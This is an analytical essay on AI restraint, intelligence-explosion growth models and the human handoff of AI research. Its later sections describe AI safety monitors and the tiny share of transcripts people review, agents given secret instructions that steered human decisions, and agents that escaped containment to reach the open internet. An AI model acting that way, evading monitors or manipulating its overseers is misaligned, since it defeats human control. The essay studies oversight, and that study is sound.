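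President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. He had less to lose by stopping, because the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An international convention banning biological weapons took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A defector revealed the programme's scale in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The convention had no system of inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

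Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test because the temptation to build them was strong. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. According to Maas, roughly 31 to 38 countries started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most gave it up. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The material for a bomb is hard to make, and since 1970 most countries have accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers also protected their allies, who therefore had less need for bombs of their own. Governments didn't prevent nuclear weapons from being developed, and North Korea left the treaty and tested one in 2006, but governments have kept the weapons to far fewer countries than could have built them.

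### Which of the conditions AI meets

Restraint was easier when few people could develop the technology, when others could see what they were doing, when waiting had few drawbacks, and when the profession disapproved of anyone who went ahead. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Few capable actors | Visible activity | Modest gains forgone | Strong professional norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
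| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Reproductive cloning | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Partly | No | Partly | Not in the Soviet programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Advanced AI in 2026 | Yes, at the frontier | Partly | No | Partly |

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI, and they depend on scarce chips. Their data centres are large and easy to find, but it is harder to see what happens inside them. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

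AI differs most from the cases in which restraint held best in how much there is to gain from it. Maas adds that projects are easier to abandon when they earn nothing until they are finished. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, so they have a reason to continue at every step.

Professional norms exist in AI but are much weaker than in medicine. Many employees of leading companies signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, yet most of those companies' researchers continue to make AI more capable. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work in a field where so many people have already built careers. Taboos can also break quickly. For decades climate scientists avoided research on cooling the planet artificially, but in 2006 a prominent scientist broke the taboo, and the number of papers soon increased more than 20-fold.

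Automating research would weaken these norms further, along with other controls that work through researchers. He Jiankui's peers could punish him because he cared about his standing, but the owner of an AI system that does research may not belong to a profession with any norms on the matter. The record of restraint is evidence against determinism, but it also shows how AI could bring technological progress closer to what determinists describe.

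AI's closest match in the table is nuclear weapons, which also offered large gains and which few actors could build. Governments limited their spread by controlling materials, inspecting one another and offering protection to countries that went without. Similar methods might work for AI, but AI Impacts warns that the same degree of success might not be enough. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and so far this has not destroyed the world. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, controls on AI would have to prevent every failure.

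### Delaying, redirecting and preventing

People who say a technology cannot be stopped often mean that nobody can prevent it forever. That is a much higher standard than delaying it or redirecting effort towards something safer. The Asilomar scientists only delayed their experiments, and used the time to make them safer. Governments that subsidized solar power redirected investment without banning coal. Cloning comes closest to prevention among the five cases, but 30 years is still a short time.

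Permanent prevention is so difficult because it takes only one breach to end it. Suppose that each of *N* actors has a chance *h* of breaking the restraint in any year, independently of the others. On average, the first breach comes in year

1 / (1 − (1 − *h*)^*N*)

With three actors and a 1% chance each, that is about year 34. With 30 actors, it is about year 4. The restraint is permanent only if *h* is zero, however many actors there are, but a small group might keep it long enough to be useful. As AI becomes cheaper to develop, *N* grows, so a delay that a few companies could manage today may soon need many more participants.

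Restraint can also end because people change their minds. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban. The ban spared people on the ground that noise for 52 years, even if a determinist might see the repeal as evidence that the technology could only be delayed. A government that can lift a ban when circumstances change also has more control than one that can only wait.

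The proposals for AI would require very different amounts of restraint. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, a delay on the scale of Asilomar, although the companies would give up far more money. MIRI's halt could last for decades and would have to cover every country able to build superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted that long, but it let five countries keep their bombs and did not stop others from building their own.

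## Whether automated AI research would outrun human decisions

A government that wants even a year's delay to study a new kind of AI must notice it, agree on a rule and enforce the rule before it is too late. Whether a government could do this depends on how fast AI would improve once AI systems did the research. Economists have adapted a formula from growth theory to estimate this. Depending on the numbers they put in, progress either becomes ten times faster within a year and a half or gradually fades.

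### The feedback loop as an equation

Each improvement in AI software lets a company's chips do more research, but the next improvement is harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance between these two effects with one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × *E*^λ

- *A* is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little compute it needs to do a given task.
- dA/dt is the speed at which that quality rises.
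- *E* is effective research labour, the number of human and AI researchers adjusted for their ability.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

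In most industries *E* is a number of people and grows slowly. Under full automation it depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that gains in ability add to research labour in the same proportion, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. Then *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, with *c* as another constant:

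growth rate = *c* × A^(λ−β)

Each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if *r* is below 1, it slows.

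### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an *r* of about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all nine take

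4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 4.5-month figure roughly matches Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which found that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

The second case uses an adjustment from Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose estimates Chan and colleagues averaged. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute for experiments accounts for about two thirds of the combined effect of compute and labour. If labour grows and compute does not, λ therefore falls to a third of its value. With λ = 0.47 and β still 1.01, *r* is 0.46, and each doubling takes about 46% longer than the one before.

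| Doubling of software quality | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 6.6 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Sixth | 1.2 months | 2.5 years |
| Ninth | 2 weeks | 7.6 years |
| All nine | 17 months | 23 years |

Both cases start from today's pace, so they leave out any jump in speed when AI researchers first arrive in large numbers. If the workforce suddenly became a thousand times larger, the formula would make research in the second case about 25 times faster at the start, and the nine doublings would take 11 months instead of 23 years. In the first case, 17 months of progress would take less than an hour. That is absurd, because experiments take time to run, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the formula sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Automation will probably also arrive more gradually than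 this. But the second case shows that even with an *r* below 1, a burst of progress could be too fast to manage before it eventually fades.

### How well anyone knows *r*

To estimate *r*, Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of published papers, their measure of research effort, with improvements in software. Their central estimate for language models is 1.89, and their analysis gives a 90% probability that the value lies between 1.07 and 3.21. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.26, with a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, the 90% range is 0.38 to 2.71. The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning therefore include values below 1. An earlier study of computer chess had a central estimate of 0.83.

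Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, for example, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision, so counting only papers about language misses some of the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's staff and compute, and got about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. If so, total effort grew more slowly than the estimate assumes, each unit of effort achieved more, and the true *r* is higher.

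Chan and colleagues give further reasons why *r* could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training. Most also treat a cleverer AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary AIs, although mediocre researchers, however many, may not be able to replace a genius.

The main reason to expect a lower *r* is that compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover. Some software improvements, including the transformer, help large models much more than small ones, so they might have achieved little without the added compute. If AI research had to continue with a fixed amount of compute, *r* would be lower than the historical data suggest.

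How fast progress accelerates depends on λ as well as *r*. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated work that Chan and colleagues themselves expect. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed at 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster, instead of 17.

The result also depends on how long the first doubling takes. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an older estimate, that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, with its own estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold. If Chan and colleagues' other numbers stay the same, the 17 months would become about 29 at the threefold rate and about eight at the 60-fold rate. But the higher figures describe how much less compute developers need to reach a level that others have already reached,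 which may be easier than advancing the frontier.

### Very fast growth without infinity

Taken literally, Chan and colleagues' example continues past a tenfold pace. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months, when software quality would become infinite. On a graph, the curve would approach a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Researchers in this field do not generally expect this, since the formula would break down first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) asks what it would take for growth even to head toward an asymptote.

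Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the exponent in dA/dt = *k*A^*r*, which equals 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, and in the 17-month example they are almost equal because β is close to 1. They differ more when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which give an exponent of 1.2 and a ratio of 1.5.

In Ord's equation, any exponent above 1 produces a vertical asymptote. Slightly different equations, such as one in which the speed of progress is proportional to *A* × log *A*, produce growth that is faster than any exponential but has no vertical asymptote.

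A more practical obstacle to reaching a vertical asymptote is that AI improves in steps, with each system helping to build the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it can never fall below a week, at most 52 generations fit into a year, and because each brings a finite improvement, the total improvement is also finite. To reach an asymptote, generation time would have to approach zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Generations lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

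Ord thinks generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but improving the first stage of training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking equipment could take decades. Without progress in these slower processes, the faster ones would probably run out of improvements. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over from people, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

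Automated AI research would be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion, because institutions would still have to cope with faster progress. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### What could slow the loop

#### Compute for experiments

If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments. How much this would matter depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, adding labour eventually achieves almost nothing.

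Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how the ratio of compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which would make an explosion very unlikely.

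The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

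*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which software progress depends on investment in compute. This assumption rules out an explosion from software alone, so the result is not separate evidence that compute is a bottleneck.

Even if limited compute constrains AI research, software progress could still accelerate a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that under one standard formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster on today's compute. At that maximum speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days.

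#### Data

Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid both problems by letting models practise on tasks that a computer can mark. Much of AI research also allows quick tests, since an AI can change code and measure whether it runs faster, whereas tests in biology are slower and their results less clear.

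Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that abilities useful for AI research may accelerate before broader ones do. AI development would then outpace its regulators sooner than drug development would outpace its own. The slow pace of clinical trials would also give regulators of medicines more time.

#### Tasks that AI cannot do

Chan and colleagues' equation assumes full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period when people still do some of the work. During that period, AI has to take over more kinds of research task, because otherwise the remaining human tasks slow the whole process. At the same time, it has to do more work per unit of compute, because otherwise the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

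Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates *r* at 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). So automation seems to be advancing fast enough, while efficiency is close to the threshold. An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs.

Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49% probability. The simulations leave out experiment compute, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. They also treat an AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, which may understate its value. The more useful result is that the speed of efficiency progress is worth measuring. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations where that progress was slowest, but occurred in 85% of the fifth where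 it was fastest.

#### Long training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the 17-month example, the third doubling of software quality already takes less time than that. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, progress at ten times today's pace would require each run to deliver what now takes 30 months, so each model would have to be about a hundred times better than the last.

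Automated researchers could conceivably collect many improvements during one training run and build them all into the next. People could then decide every three months, between runs, whether to continue, though each decision would concern an enormous step. Companies can also avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these methods can achieve.

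### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test results into one score. Their model multiplies three effects: how much software improves with more research effort, how much the index rises with better software, and how much research effort grows with a higher index. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

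They put the first response at about 1 and the second at 6.5, so the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required them to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. The post *My picture of the present in AI* gives much lower figures: 1.6 times faster for engineering, but only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster for overall AI progress, because engineering is just one part of the work.

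The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself over that period. But 9% is an average, and during those months AI went from offering programmers doubtful help to writing most of the leading companies' code, so the latest points have probably added more than the early ones. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

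### Seventeen months and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked. They agreed on the law in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026, five years and three months after its proposal.

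If AI research had become fully automated on the day of the proposal and sped up as in Chan and colleagues' example, progress would have been ten times faster by September 2022, more than a year before the negotiators reached agreement.

The AI Act was slow because it needed the support of both the European Parliament and a large majority of the EU's 27 governments. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect only about a year after it was introduced in January 2025, although the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before. The table shows how much AI progress, measured in time at today's pace, would occur while each law was pending. The last row is for an emergency order that takes three days.

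| Process | Time taken | If progress is 3 times faster | If progress is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 5.3 years | 16 years | 53 years |
| SB 53, from introduction to effect | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| Emergency order | 3 days | 9 days | 30 days |

If AI progress became three times faster, a process like the EU's would probably be too slow to keep up. It would be as if lawmakers had started writing rules for AI in 2010, before neural networks dominated the field, and had begun to enforce them in 2026. If progress became ten times faster, even a law that took one year would come after a decade's worth of progress at today's pace. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress, would become three times faster by 2029,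 while skilled forecasters gave 8%. Both groups answered before the rapid automation of 2026.

How quickly a law goes out of date also depends on what it regulates. A rule that makes companies pay for the harm they cause could outlast many generations of AI, while a compute threshold would need frequent updating. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold, which the Commission can change without a new law.

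Lawmakers who waited for clear evidence of acceleration would have too little time left to pass even a law that moved as quickly as SB 53. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress is twice as fast as today after about nine and a half months, and ten times as fast less than eight months later.

### Powers prepared in advance

Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal power. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second crash of that model in five months. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model three days later, after many other countries had done so. The agency needed no new law, and it kept the planes grounded for 20 months while it investigated and Boeing fixed the fault.

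A similar power over AI research would let officials stop the work first and then take months to understand it. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance who could order a stop, which work it would cover, what evidence would justify it and when it would expire. Companies would need a tested way to carry out the order. The power would also have to cover AI that companies use only internally.

The trigger would be the hardest part of the law to write. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves later. If the law required proof of an explosion, officials might never be able to use it in time. A trigger based on the speed of progress would be more practical, perhaps combined with generation time, which Ord suggests requiring companies to report.

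Such a trigger could also go off for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies began to develop reasoning models. A rule that halted research whenever progress doubled in speed would have come close to stopping work then, well before AI could do much research. A two-week inspection would be a tolerable response to a false alarm, but a 20-month halt would be much harder to justify. It would make sense to start with a short pause and require stronger evidence for each extension.

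The 737 MAX was also an easier case because a grounded plane was no longer a danger to anyone, whatever other manufacturers did. If one government halted its own companies' AI research for 20 months while a foreign rival continued at ten times today's pace, the rival would make as much progress as today's pace would produce in almost 17 years.

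## How much of AI research people still direct

An emergency power over AI research would work only if people could tell when to use it and could carry out the order. Both become harder as AI takes over the research. Pistillo and colleagues, who proposed the reporting standard for automated research, call this transfer the "handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. Deciding covers choosing research questions and approving steps that are hard to undo, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. The handoff would be complete once AI agents developed their own successors and no person directed, reviewed or authorized any of the work.

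In late 2026, AI agents did most of the work at the leading companies, and AI monitors did most of the checking for dangerous behaviour, but people still made the main decisions. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose what to measure and what to publish.

### Doing the work

Before February 2025, Anthropic's model Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the share at more than 80% that May, and by November it was above 90%. These figures count code that the company accepted into its codebase. Anthropic's leaders had estimated 90% or more before the June report, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. People typed only some of the lines that Claude did not write, because other software generated the rest.

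The share of code written by AI shows little about who is in charge, since the person who asked for the code may have specified every detail or only named a goal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a measure of how much of the research AI performs, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy).

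| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5: fully autonomous | The whole task, without people | None of the work measured |
| 4: AI leads | Most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
| 3: AI collaborates | Large pieces under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces | More than 64% |
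| 0 to 2 | Smaller contributions, or none | Less than 10% |

The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26%, according to both Pistillo and colleagues and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Chan and colleagues give a starting share of 1% in March. Both accounts can be correct if the share rose slightly between February and March. The whole increase took about half a year.

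Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. The Associated Press's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies include any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others include only AI that improves models fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement has been going on for years by the first definition, but Anthropic has not reached it by the second.

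Anthropic built the measure from about 15,000 tasks found in a sample of its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude was therefore judging its own independence, and having a person check a sample of the ratings could show whether this affected them.

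An average can also hide complete automation in one area. Suppose a company has 100 lines of research and AI leads 26% of the work. AI might lead about a quarter of the tasks in each line, so that people still take part in every line, or it might lead every task in 26 lines and none in the rest. In the second case, AI could already make one improvement after another in those 26 lines with little human direction. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

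#### How much faster the work goes

The apparent effect of AI gets smaller as the measure gets closer to actual progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, its research staff estimated a fourfold gain. Models improved about twice as fast as before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

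*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a study by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Without AI's help, the rate would then be about 1.2 times what it used to be. The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The estimate also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers.

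The three figures cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but they fit what one would expect if the steps people still do limit how fast research moves. METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

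OpenAI's figures also show that AI agents do a large amount of work but still need people. In September, OpenAI reported three agent workdays per human workday, and by November the ratio had risen to 5.7. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, in which an agent may get much more or much less done than a person does in a day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

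### Reviewing the work

Anthropic uses two kinds of AI monitors. One kind checks an agent's action before it happens and can block it. IT之家 reports that these monitors blocked about one in every 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions Anthropic analysed for August, or over 20,000 actions. The other kind reads transcripts of what agents have already done. It raises roughly 100,000 flags a week, and people review about 50 of them.

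Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues work it out from the share that the monitors flag, which is one or two in every thousand:

- If the monitors flag two in a thousand, there are 100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week. People review 50 of them, or 0.0001%.
- If they flag one in a thousand, there are 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million. People review 0.00005%.

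People therefore review between one transcript in a million and one in two million. At that rate, picking transcripts at random would almost never find a rare problem. If 1,000 of 100 million transcripts showed an agent sabotaging research, a random sample of 50 would include one about 0.05% of the time. The human reviewers are useful only if the AI systems send them the right transcripts.

The 0.0001% figure covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and counts only transcripts that reach people through this safety process. It excludes other supervision, such as when an engineer reads an agent's code, tells it to try something else or rejects its results. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous actions people miss.

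AI companies could close some of the gap, but not all of it. If a person needed five minutes for each transcript, reading all of them would take 100,000 to 200,000 full-time reviewers, more than any AI company could employ. Reading every flagged transcript would take about 200. That would be expensive, and many flags are probably false alarms, but a large company could do it if it thought the filters were missing too much.

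OpenAI's reporting implies that the company sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' records for review, a larger share than Anthropic did. The comparison is rough because OpenAI published its figures in March, months before Anthropic, and the companies may define a record differently. On either company's figures, AI does nearly all of the safety monitoring.

People play a larger part in checking whether code works, but AI now does some of this work too. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed code change before the company accepts it. When Anthropic tested this tool on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused failures of its website claude.ai. Human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can read it.

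### Deciding what to do

People still make most of the decisions. At OpenAI they set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company classified what its coding agents wrote for researchers between January and August 2026 and found that very little of it was high-level planning. Chief executives, safety committee members and other senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic still approve the most consequential steps. Amodei, for example, recently announced that Anthropic would delay its next large training run.

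But the decisions that people keep can become fewer and more general. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment.

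The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the experiment is stronger evidence that AI can run a well-defined project than that it can produce useful research. It also shows that people can be said to "set the direction" when they have made only two decisions. Both mattered, because a bad scoring method could have led the agents to perfect the wrong thing. But someone who made only such decisions would learn much less about why the experiment produced its result.

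Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

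The 64% figure covers only moments when people had chosen badly, so it does not show that the AI had better judgement overall. In 127 other cases, where the person's next step had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An AI with that record would be useful to consult when a researcher was stuck, but it would be a poor replacement for a researcher who was doing well. Still, the increase over five months is a reason to expect companies to delegate more of these choices to AI.

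#### Whether a human decision has any effect

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI showed that it could still stop its own research. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some other work resumed sooner under stronger controls.

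OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, when it found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities and allowed researchers to run it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to models of Astra's class fell by another 59%, but researchers made up for about 85% of the fall by moving their work to other models. The restriction controlled the use of one model but hardly changed the total amount of this kind of research. Restricting a dangerous model therefore does not necessarily slow research down.

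People may also approve decisions that an AI has in effect made for them. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents advised people on research decisions. Each agent had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some might have chosen it anyway, but the result shows why a signature on a training plan is weak evidence that a person made the decision. Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions as AI does more of the research, though it has not said which ones.

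Pistillo and colleagues think the companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, but the companies' stated aims are more limited. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, and says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement. Kaplan wrote on 4 December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If the companies keep to this, they could be technically able to remove people from the process and still decide against it. The pressure to remove them would grow as human approval became the slowest remaining step.

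### The cryptography that two companies kept secret

In December 2026, people had to decide what to do with a dangerous discovery that AI had helped to make. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both also moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

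This is good evidence that people can still keep a discovery secret, at least for now, even when AI does much of the discovering. An AI that finds a way to break a code does not have to publish it, and the companies could recognize the danger and give others time to prepare.

Keeping the methods secret may not work for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, just as Bell and Gray separately invented the telephone, so a third could probably find them too. Competitors and governments also know from the announcement that there is something to look for. The companies could also have to restrict access to their models, because a user with a capable enough model might repeat the discovery. The secrecy does give other organizations time to replace their cryptography.

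Two companies made this choice for everyone who uses the internet. They consulted a government, but the public learned of the weaknesses only after the companies had decided what to withhold. That may be the safest procedure in an emergency, since an open debate about the details would have revealed them. But it is a much narrower kind of human control than a law or treaty, and it depended on both companies choosing responsibly.

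### Telling delegation from loss of control

During 2026, AI agents from all the leading companies acted outside the environments meant to contain them, and some broke into other organizations' systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a search of internal records at Anthropic alone identified four cybersecurity tests in which models had reached the open internet. In these cases companies failed to control particular AI systems, but people could still investigate and impose new restrictions.

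Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs in November that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, believes AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if AI stays on its current course, though the institute is not certain. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) also quotes Burnham's own assessment that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute's forecast is compatible with people still being in charge in late 2026.

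People can delegate AI research and keep control of it as long as they can still understand the research, refuse what AI proposes and take back the work. A company in which AI writes 90% of the code could be firmly under human direction, while managers at a company where AI writes half could be approving whatever it proposes.

There are early signs that AI developers may not fully understand their own code. Anthropic has acknowledged that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand", in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote. One of its employees described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Complicated software has always caused such days, so a better test would be to ask researchers to predict how a proposed change will affect a model before they see the result. Researchers would be losing the knowledge they need to direct the work if their predictions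 got steadily worse while the AI's improved, or if they could explain a new model only by repeating the AI's account of it.

Trends in human corrections are harder to interpret. For a year, Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. The company sees this as evidence that Claude's work has improved, and improvement probably explains much of the change. But Anthropic counts a session as successful when another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. If staff checked less carefully and missed more mistakes, they would also make fewer corrections, which could raise the measured success rate.

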